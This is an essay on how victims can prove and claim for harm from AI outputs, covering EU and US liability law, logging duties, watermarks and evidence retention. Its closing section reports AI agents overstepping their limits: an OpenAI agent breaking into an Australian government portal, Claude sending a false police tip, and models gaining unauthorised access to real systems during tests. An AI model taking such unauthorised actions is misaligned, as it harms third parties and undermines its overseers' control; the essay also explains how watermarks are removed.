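Even a model's developer usually cannot trace an output to a cause among the model's billions of numerical parameters. A claimant therefore needs evidence of what the developer did, such as what data it trained the model on, which risks it found in testing and which filters it left out. Jake Moffatt did not need such evidence against Air Canada because the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's web page.

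Generative systems can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a question 1% of the time. If the company repeats the question 100 times, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that it never sees the dangerous reply. It could then truthfully tell the court that it could not reproduce the fault. It would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

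*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes, with good reason, some lawyers' conclusion that AI is too unpredictable for anyone to prove causation. Negligence law generally asks whether a company could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact sentence the AI produced. The provider of a health chatbot knows that the chatbot will sometimes give bad advice, even if nobody can predict who will receive it. Victims' practical problem is usually a lack of evidence.

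Several parties may also have contributed to one output. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the system, and the user who gave it the task. Each can blame another, and the claimant may not know whose decision led to the harm. American law gives little guidance on how to divide responsibility for AI agents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls it "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

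The user's own conduct matters most when the user is the victim. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They had more than 3,000 pages of his conversations with ChatGPT, so they could show what it had written. OpenAI replied in November, denying that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by getting around the safeguards.

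### What American courts have decided

Lawsuits over self-harm have established that some claims can go ahead but have settled little about causation. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claim proceed. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court held that the app could count as a product because her claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

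Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

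A state has two advantages over a family. Its attorney general can usually demand documents before suing, and it can normally claim that a company misled consumers without proving that a chatbot caused one person's death. But because the state can win without proving anything about a particular victim, a victim's family might still have to prove causation in its own case. The state's evidence could help the family if the court makes it public.

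Defamation claims have gone worse for claimants. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist asking about a lawsuit that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025, because the journalist had not believed the statement, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown that the company was careless or that he had lost anything. Ashley MacIsaac has much better evidence of damage, since the First Nation that cancelled his concert believed Google's summary.

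The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely connected him with the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They settled in August 2025, and he became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. Because the case settled, it produced no ruling that later claimants could rely on.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must implement it in national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

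The new rules count software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treat an AI provider as a manufacturer. They don't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the result.

However, the recitals (introductory notes) in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) state that information is not a product, which could exclude many claims about chatbots. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the Court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot provider could argue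 that its answers are information too. A claimant could reply that the newspaper only carried a columnist's words, whereas the software composed the answer itself. The claimant's argument seems stronger, because the recitals describe software as able to cause damage "through its execution", but courts have yet to decide.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If an AI agent deletes someone's family photographs and she cannot restore them, she may have a claim. Financial loss, breach of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves for a claim.

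That excludes much of the harm AI outputs cause. A European in Moffatt's position has lost only money, and a rejected loan applicant has suffered no injury that the directive recognises. A musician described as a sex offender in a search summary would have to use defamation law. A woman whose photograph an AI tool has altered to remove her clothes could claim only if she developed a recognised psychological condition, in which case she could also claim lost income. Other national and EU laws still apply to all of them.

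Where the directive does apply, its rules on evidence are its main benefit. Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains that manufacturers typically know far more than injured people do about how the products work. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in a form the claimant can understand. The company can also obtain evidence from her, which might include her medical records or chat history.

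The claimant still has the burden of proof, but the court must presume certain facts unless the company disproves them.

| Presumed fact | Condition |
|---|---|
| **Defect** | The defendant does not disclose relevant evidence when it has to |
| **Defect** | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage |
| **Defect** | An obvious malfunction during foreseeable or ordinary use caused the damage |
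| **Causation** | The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect |
| **Defect, causation or both** | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the fact in question is likely |

For the presumption to have any effect, "likely" in the last row must mean a probability of less than 50%. A claimant who has shown that something is more probable than not has already met the ordinary standard and gains nothing from the presumption. National courts may well differ on how much lower the threshold is.

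A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the cause was a software update, or the lack of a necessary one, within its control. This exception should cover most chatbots that run on the provider's own servers. Someone else's contribution does not reduce what the company owes the victim, so a provider could not avoid liability by blaming another user's prompt. The victim's own fault can reduce the amount owed. Companies cannot limit liability for these injuries by contract, so a clause in a chatbot's terms of use that tried to do so would have no effect. If several companies are liable, the victim can recover the whole sum from any of them.

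### One claim under both sets of rules

Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks the AI assistant in a health app whether she can also take ibuprofen, which increases the risk of bleeding. It tells her the combination is safe. She takes ibuprofen for a week and ends up in hospital with a stomach bleed. She claims €9,000, made up of €2,400 in lost wages, €600 she spent on care and €6,000 for pain and suffering. The app deleted the conversation after 30 days, and she has no screenshot.

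Under ordinary negligence rules, she first has to prove that the assistant gave the advice. The company repeats her question 100 times and gets the right answer each time, but there would be about a one-in-three chance of this even if the assistant made the mistake in 1% of conversations. She must then show that the company was careless, probably by finding out how it tested the assistant on drug interactions. Courts in much of continental Europe have limited powers to make the company hand over such records. A software expert might charge more than the €9,000 she is claiming.

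Causation is also uncertain, because warfarin can cause bleeding on its own. Suppose that in any week 2 in 1,000 patients like her would bleed without ibuprofen and 5 in 1,000 with it. Three of those five would not otherwise have bled, so there is a 60% chance that the ibuprofen caused her bleed. Suppose there is also an 80% chance that she would not have taken it without the app's advice. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that the advice caused the bleed is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. A judge who multiplied the two probabilities would rule against her, but many judges would consider each step separately and rule in her favor.

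The directive would help her if the court treated the app as a product. She would not have to prove carelessness. If she made her claim plausible, for example with her medical records and account history, the court could order the company to disclose its test results and any remaining logs. If the company had this evidence and withheld it, the court would presume that the app was defective.

Once she has established the defect, or the court has presumed it, the court also presumes causation, because bleeding is a typical result of that drug combination. The company could try to show that she would have taken ibuprofen anyway, but that is much harder for it to prove about a stranger than it would have been for her to deny. The medical statistics also support her case.

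| | Negligence | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| **What the app wrote** | She proves it | She makes it plausible, then asks for the records |
| **Carelessness** | She proves it | Not needed |
| **Defect** | Not a separate element | She proves it, or a presumption applies |
| **Causation** | She proves it | Presumed, and the company may disprove it |

She could still lose. The directive penalises a company for withholding evidence at its disposal, but this company may have deleted the conversation before she complained, so its duty to keep logs matters as much as its duty to disclose them. Without the logs, she might have to rely on the last presumption in the earlier table, where the meaning of "likely" is unclear. The company could also argue that the app warned users to consult a doctor, since a court considers how a manufacturer presents its product when deciding what safety people may expect.

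### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in September 2022 for claims that depend on fault. The AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to the output that caused the damage. Claimants would still have had to show that the output caused their damage. They would also have had to prove the fault, unless the defendant withheld evidence. The proposal covered any damage for which national law offered compensation, so it could have helped people who complained of discrimination or a breach of privacy.

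The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the EU's institutions. Victims whom the Product Liability Directive did not cover had to rely on ordinary national rules, which vary considerably across the 27 member countries.

Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reports that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The Act lets regulators fine companies, but fines do not compensate victims, so her answer does not really address the complaint.

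### The CLAIM Act and other American bills

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new AI rules. But the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

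Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, an early version published for comment, on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by the developers' agents. That would help someone like Scott Shambaugh, who had no contract with the developer of the agent that attacked him, though he would still have to identify the developer. Stanciuc adds that the developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

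A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so the claimant would have to argue about what was reasonable. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 takes the CLAIM Act's approach to chatbots. A provider would have a duty to ensure that its chatbot does not injure users, and could be liable even after taking all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill was in committee in mid-November.

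Another federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would change what counts as proof. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a provision that would let a court infer from the circumstances that a design defect caused the harm. Breaching a relevant safety law would establish a defect outright, whereas the EU directive only presumes one. Bexis (2025), on a blog written by lawyers for drug and device manufacturers, calls this provision "biased" because complying with the law would not protect a company in the same way. The criticism has some force, but safety rules are usually minimum standards, and a company can meet them while knowing of a danger they do not address.

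Under a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable, with each one's share depending on its actual contribution. No company could defend itself by saying that the model "acted on its own". Air Canada tried a similar defence over its chatbot and lost.

### The presumption that computers work

A 1984 law required prosecutors in English criminal courts to show that a computer was working properly before they used its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, the year the Post Office began installing its Horizon accounting system. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine is in order unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant raised a real doubt, prosecutors again had to prove that the machine was reliable.

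The subpostmasters found it nearly impossible to raise that doubt, because Fujitsu and the Post Office, which was prosecuting them, held the evidence of Horizon's faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon was at fault. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for its data but received only part of it. She was pregnant when the court sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

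The error records reached court only after more than 500 people brought a group action. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, criticising the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems. The presumption was only one cause of the scandal, because honest disclosure would have given the defendants the evidence to rebut it.

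The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. It distinguished evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, from material that a device stores, such as text messages. Requiring an expert for every text message would badly delay trials. A group of lawyers and computer scientists had already suggested a cheaper process, in which prosecutors would first disclose known bugs, audits and changes to the system, and would have to prove the system's reliability only if those documents raised doubts.

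The same idea could work in tribunals. The English presumption that a computer was in order suits AI particularly badly, because a generative system can write a false sentence while operating exactly as its developer designed it. Showing that the system was in order would not establish whether the sentence was true. American judges have moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025 they published for comment a draft federal rule, Rule 707, that would require machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability test for expert witnesses when no expert presents it.

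### Should the burden move to the provider?

Strict liability and a reversed burden of proof both make a claimant's task easier, and people often confuse them. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove the rest of the claim. When the burden is reversed, a fact still matters to the claim, but the defendant must disprove it.

In an article republished by Factkeepers as *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), Deven Desai argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies that expect large revenues from AI. The case for reversing the burden of proof rests on access to evidence. The provider can search its logs and rerun its tests at much lower cost than a claimant who has to hire an expert. The provider also has a reason to keep records if missing ones count against it.

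Other areas of law already shift part of the burden of proof to the defendant. Under Britain's Equality Act, a claimant who proves facts that suggest discrimination wins unless the employer shows that it did not discriminate. Under the GDPR, a company that has broken the rules and caused damage must pay unless it proves that it was not responsible for the event. In both cases the claimant must prove something first, so an accusation alone is not enough.

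Ramakrishnan writes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that fear of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society depends on them to find. A developer that tests for a danger creates a document that a claimant can use against it. Reversing the burden of proof would partly reduce this problem, because a company with no test results could not prove that it had been careful, but the company might still avoid tests it expected to fail.

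A provider may also be unable to disprove an accusation. It can check its own servers, but it has no record of what people produced with their own copies of an open-weight model. A large company could settle weak claims for less than the cost of fighting them, which would attract more weak claims, and a small company might not be able to afford to settle or fight. Fully reversing the burden of proof would also reward anyone who could fake a convincing output.

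A conditional rule avoids most of these problems. The claimant should first have to produce evidence that makes her account plausible. The provider should then have to disclose its records, and the burden of proof should shift to the provider if it withholds them or failed to keep records the law required. This is close to the EU directive's approach, but the directive covers too few kinds of damage. Extending it to discrimination and privacy claims would do far more in the cases where AI now harms people than strengthening its presumptions would.

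### Fabricated evidence

Victims of synthetic nudes often do not have to prove that the picture is fake, because laws such as the Take It Down Act cover both real and altered images. But a victim who wants to sue the provider of the tool has to show that AI made the picture and which system did. Whether a recording is fake also matters to someone it shows committing a crime.

Detection software gives only limited help. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. If half the images in dispute are synthetic, a flagged image has a 90% chance of being synthetic. If only one in ten is synthetic, the chance falls to 50%, which is not enough for a tribunal. There is often better evidence, such as the original photograph with the same pose and background, or the provider's record of the request. In the South Carolina case, Grok had posted its picture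 publicly in reply to a user.

Claimants can fabricate evidence too. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California, the claimants submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded that it was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. Faking a screenshot of a chatbot's reply takes less skill than making a deepfake video, and tribunals that decide small claims on written evidence rarely have an expert to check one. The provider's log would usually show whether the screenshot is genuine, so honest claimants and providers both benefit when a log exists.

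AI-written arguments are a more common problem, and most people who submit them mean no harm. In 2023 Felicity Harber, a British taxpayer without a lawyer, appealed to a tax tribunal against a penalty and cited nine earlier decisions that did not exist. The tribunal accepted that she had not known this, but pointed out that invented cases waste its time and the other side's. She lost the appeal on its merits.

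People who cannot afford lawyers have good reason to use AI, and a clear AI-drafted account of real events may be easier to decide on than a confused handwritten one. Institutions can ask claimants for documents and dates, and leave the legal research to the tribunal member. British Columbia's tribunal handled this fairly sensibly in its 2025 decision to fine X. According to the Canadian Technology Law Association's *Tribunal Fines X Over Failure to Take Down Intimate Image, Worldwide* (2025), it censured the complainant for using AI but still ruled in her favour. The important facts did not depend on her drafting, because X had told her that it had blocked the image only in Canada.

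## What must providers record so that a claim can be decided?

A right to see a company's records is of little use if the company never made any or has deleted them. In the warfarin example, the app had deleted the conversation, so neither side could show what advice the woman received. A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and produced.

### What a log has to contain

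A tribunal member or ombudsman usually has to find out which system and version produced the output, what the input and output were, who made the request, who saw the result, and what any human did. The table shows how a log entry for the warfarin conversation, time-stamped 09:14 on 14 January 2027, might record these details.

| Question | Sample entry | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
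| **Which system?** | Health app assistant, built on another company's model | Whom to claim against |
| **Which version?** | Model of 3 December; instructions no. 58; drug-interaction filter off | Whether the fault existed that day |
| **What input?** | "I take warfarin. Can I use ibuprofen for my back?" | Whether she mentioned warfarin |
| **What output?** | "Yes, you can safely take them together." | Whether the app gave the advice at all |
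| **Who asked?** | Account 7F3C (name held in a separate file) | Whether the claimant is the person who received the advice |
| **Who saw it?** | Account 7F3C only | How far the output spread |
| **What did a human do?** | Nobody reviewed the answer | Whether an employee could have caught the mistake |

The recorded version has to cover the model, the written instructions that the company gives it, and any filters, because a change to any of them can change the answer. If a claimant complains about an answer from January and the company repeats her question 100 times in June on a version released in April, the results are weak evidence of how the system behaved in January. The company also has to keep the old version in working order. An ombudsman cannot rerun a refused loan application with a false debt removed if the lender has deleted the software and kept only its version number.

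Providers need to record the full input, including earlier messages in the conversation and any web pages the system retrieved. If the woman mentioned warfarin ten messages before she asked about ibuprofen, a log of only the final exchange would make a dangerous answer look reasonable. In Ashley MacIsaac's case, the pages retrieved for the search summary could show whether the system had mixed him up with someone else or repeated another site's mistake.

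Records of who saw an output matter most for false statements and intimate images, where compensation depends partly on the audience. The provider of the tool often cannot know who the audience was, because the user copies the picture and posts it on another platform, which has those records.

For decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, a record of human involvement should include what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and whether the reviewer changed anything. If a log shows that one employee approved 300 refusals in ten minutes, an average of two seconds each, that would be strong evidence against a British lender that claimed "meaningful human involvement" to avoid the rules on automated decisions.

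The provider keeps the log and may have a reason to change it. Fujitsu's staff could alter the accounts of Post Office branches remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. One protection is for each log entry to include a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the entry before it. If someone later edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. If the provider also deposits the last hash of each day with an outside body, it cannot later rebuild the whole chain without detection. These measures reveal tampering, but not events that the system never recorded.

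### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires much less than this. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These are events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and let deployers watch how it operates. These purposes concern the safety of the product as a whole. The article does not expressly require a credit-scoring system to record each applicant's data and score, although it would be hard to monitor the system without those records.

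Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Someone wrongly stopped by the police could therefore learn which image produced the match and who confirmed it. The rule does not require a record of inputs that matched nobody.

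Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for a time suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control", in the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. If a bank runs a vendor's software on its own servers, the bank will probably have the logs and the vendor may have none. Financial institutions must keep their logs with the other documents that financial regulation requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

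None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's July 2026 amendments postponed them, along with the other high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The exemption for systems already on the market also applies to these duties. The Commission can also relax the logging rules for some regulated products if other EU law gives equal protection.

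Ordinary chatbots and image generators are not on the high-risk list, so the six-month minimum will not cover Grok's pictures or most bad advice, even after 2027. What their providers keep depends on company policy and other laws.

Victims also need a record of their own complaint. The FTC advises, but does not require, platforms covered by the Take It Down Act to be ready to demonstrate compliance and to make removal requests easy to track, for example by giving each one a confirmation or report number and sharing status updates. The number is useful because the 48-hour limit for removal runs from a valid request, and a platform might otherwise dispute when the request arrived. At little cost, lenders could print a log number on every refusal letter, and chatbot providers could show one beside every answer. A complainant could then quote the number, and the company could find the entry without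 searching her whole account.

### Claims that outlast the logs

The AI Act's six-month minimum is short compared with the time the law gives people to complain. The periods below come from different legal systems, and the minimum would not apply to all of them, but they show how large the gap is.

| | Time allowed | Share of that time covered by six months of logs |
|---|---|---|
| **Application for a poster's identity, Singapore** | 12 months | 50% |
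| **Product-liability claim, EU** | 3 years | 17% |
| **Action by the EU's AI Office against a company** | 5 years | 10% |
| **Complaint to the UK Financial Ombudsman Service** | Usually 6 years | 8% |
| **Claim under the US DEFIANCE bill** | 10 years | 5% |

The real gap can be wider because some of these periods, including Singapore's 12 months according to its Ministry of Law, start only when the victim finds out. Suppose someone posts a synthetic nude of a woman on 1 February and she discovers it on 10 September. She has until the following September to ask who posted it. If the platform deletes connection records after six months, the records she needs were gone by early August, before she knew the picture existed. The commission might approve her application but be unable to identify the poster.

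Claimants have three years to bring an EU product claim, starting when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. This is fair to someone whose illness appears slowly, but it makes early deletion of records more damaging.

Logs may be gone before a complaint reaches an ombudsman, even if the person complains immediately. A British borrower who complains to a lender on the day it refuses credit, and then uses all the time the rules allow, reaches the ombudsman nearly eight months later. If the lender deleted its logs after six months without checking for open complaints, it would have none to send.

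The law could require companies to stop deleting records when someone complains and to keep a smaller record of everything else. That would be better than matching the storage period to the longest time limit for claims, which would make companies keep everybody's conversations for years.

### Marks on the content itself

A picture or text can carry part of the record itself, as provenance data about its origin and later edits. This is useful when the victim has a copy of the output but doesn't know where it came from. The most widely supported standard is Content Credentials, developed by a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. When a tool makes a picture, it computes the picture's hash, adds its own name and the date, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the record belongs to this picture and that nobody has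 changed it.

A picture can easily lose its Content Credentials. A screenshot creates a new file without them, and many platforms discard attached data when a user uploads a picture. The absence of Content Credentials therefore doesn't show whether a picture is real.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In an image, it consists of tiny changes to many pixels, which a detector can often still recognise after someone has resaved or slightly cropped the picture. For text, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a method in 2023. Before the model chooses each word, a secret rule sorts its vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words, and the model leans towards green. A reader notices nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and a text of T words contains G green ones, the test score is

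z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a watermark labels half the vocabulary green and the model picks green words 70% of the time. A 200-word answer would contain about 140 green words instead of the 100 expected by chance. Fewer than one in 100 million unwatermarked texts of that length would contain that many (z ≈ 5.7). A 20-word sentence would contain about 14 green words, but so many or more would appear in about 6% of human-written sentences of that length. The method can therefore identify a long AI-written article but not a single false sentence that ruins someone's reputation.

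Anyone with moderate skill can also remove a watermark. Paraphrasing a text replaces the green words. Adding random noise to a picture and having another image model redraw it can erase the pattern while leaving the scene almost the same. A determined abuser will do this, but many people who make a fake nude of a colleague will not.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect that AI made it. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by then had until 2 December. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the extra four months did not apply to the article's other duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system and disclosing deepfakes. According to the law firm Cobalt, the Commission has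 published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

The European duty is met once a detector can identify the content as artificial. The mark doesn't have to name the provider, though a victim needs that name before she can complain to anyone. Other laws require more. California's AI Transparency Act, due to take effect on the same day in August, requires large providers to embed their name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. China has required the provider's name or code and a content number in the file's data since September 2025. India's rules of February 2026 require a unique identifier where technically feasible.

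An identifier embedded in a picture shows which system and version made it, and lets the provider find the log entry that shows who requested it. Only the provider should be able to link the identifier to a user, because a publicly readable name could expose a satirist or a dissident. The provider should need an order from a court or commissioner before it tells anyone who the user is.

### Models that leave no provider log

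When someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, no server logs the request, and the user controls whether the output carries a watermark. The code that Stability AI's partners released with the first public version of Stable Diffusion in 2022 added a watermark, but a user could switch it off by deleting a line. Researchers have since built watermarks into the model's parameters. These are harder to remove, but a skilled user can retrain the model until they disappear.

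The amended AI Act allows for differences in what providers can see. Its introductory notes suggest that a provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a web interface, could track and report misuse. Whether a correction is adequate depends on how the provider released the system, including whether it is open source.

When an abuser makes a picture on his home computer, the evidence is on that computer and on the platform where he posted the picture. The police can search the computer, but a commissioner has to work from the platform's account and connection records. Those records are therefore more important in these cases, and a platform cannot tell in advance which pictures were made this way.

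The evidence about an agent is often divided between its owner and a model provider. The software that controls the agent may run on the owner's computer and send each step to the provider's model for a decision. The provider has a log of these requests, while the owner's computer has the record of what the agent did on other people's websites. Either record might have identified the owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, but he did not know which provider to ask. Having agents sign their messages with a registered code would solve that problem, provided that their owners left the code switched on.

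### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Storage cost is rarely a good reason to delete text. A billion exchanges a day at five kilobytes each would take up about 910 terabytes after six months, which would cost around $18,000 a month to store at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month. The serious objection to keeping conversations is privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and stored conversations can leak or the police may seek them.

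In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data that it would otherwise have deleted, to protect evidence in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times and other news organisations. The news organisations feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete their chats. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered its consumer services and many developers who used its models, but not its enterprise customers or anyone with an agreement that OpenAI would keep nothing.

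OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. One user called the order mass surveillance and tried to intervene, but the judge refused the request. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The news organisations needed OpenAI to preserve chats because deleted ones could not be recovered later. But the order covered the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, very few of whom were involved in the dispute. A victim's claim normally concerns one account, one picture or one afternoon's use, so a much narrower preservation order would be enough.

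The simplest option is to keep logs for a short time and suspend deletion when someone complains. American law already works this way for child sexual abuse material, requiring a provider that reports it to the national clearing house to preserve the contents of the report for a year. Similarly, the GDPR lets a person require a company to keep personal data that it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim.

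How much a hold saves depends on how soon victims complain. If half of them do so within *m* days, and the rest follow at the same steady rate, the share who complain before the company deletes the log after *R* days is

share in time = 1 − 2^(−R/m)

Assuming a median delay *m* of 60 days, keeping logs for 30 days would help 29% of victims, six months would help 88%, and a year about 99%. Some people take much longer than that. The woman in British Columbia who won C$50,000 learned of her former partner's involvement more than two years after she found the pictures.

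People who are not users must also be able to request the hold. A man who makes a synthetic nude can delete his chat, and the woman in the picture has no account to complain from. She should be able to send the picture to the provider, which would freeze any matching log and reveal the user's name only if a court or commissioner later ordered it to.

A provider could also delete the text early but keep its fingerprint, along with the time and version, for several years. If someone produces a screenshot of a defamatory answer, the provider can compute its fingerprint and look for a match. A match proves that the system wrote the answer, and the lack of one suggests a fake or a copying error. The provider should compute the fingerprints with a secret key, or an outsider could guess short answers and test them. This works only for a claimant who kept an exact copy, so it would not have helped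 the woman who took warfarin.

Some logs have to contain the full text of conversations. A company could encrypt these logs and split the key with an independent body, so that neither could read a conversation alone. They would combine their parts only for an open case. Giving a third party the complete logs would protect them better from tampering by the company, but it would also create a single attractive target for hackers. I would not expect a small provider to run a split-key scheme itself, but an industry body could do it for many.

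For most chatbots, it would be sensible to keep the full text for six months and fingerprints for three years, and to pause deletion as soon as anyone complains. Some users will reasonably object, because six months is longer than the 30 days that OpenAI allows for deleted chats. Providers could offer a shorter period to users who ask for it, after warning them that they might lose the evidence for a claim of their own. An image tool should not offer that choice, because the person harmed by a picture is usually not the user.

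### How long victims waited to be told

Some victims cannot complain because they do not know anything has happened. In 2026, AI agents acted on outside websites without permission, and the sites' owners learned of it from the AI companies weeks or months later.

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than the public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get private data from one Australian health body, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

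| | Date | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent enters the portal** | 19 June | 0 |
| **OpenAI has documented the breach internally** | By 12 August | 54 |
| **OpenAI emails Services Australia** | 10 September | 83 |
| **Staff notice the email** | 11 September | 84 |
| **Staff confirm the vulnerability** | 15 September | 88 |
| **The prime minister's office learns of it** | About 19 September | 92 |

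OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it stayed for almost 36 hours. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

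The second case involved Claude, Anthropic's model. On 18 July a small version of it, which Anthropic had told to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police then found the tip in their own records, where the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Those records confirmed that no detective had wasted time on it, which Anthropic's log could not have shown.

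Companies found these cases because they had kept their records. OpenAI made its discovery by reviewing billions of test and training runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI had disclosed an earlier incident, and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's later and much wider search. In one case a model had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, because someone had mistakenly connected a test to the internet. Test runs like these contain few customers' secrets, so the privacy argument for deleting them early is weak.

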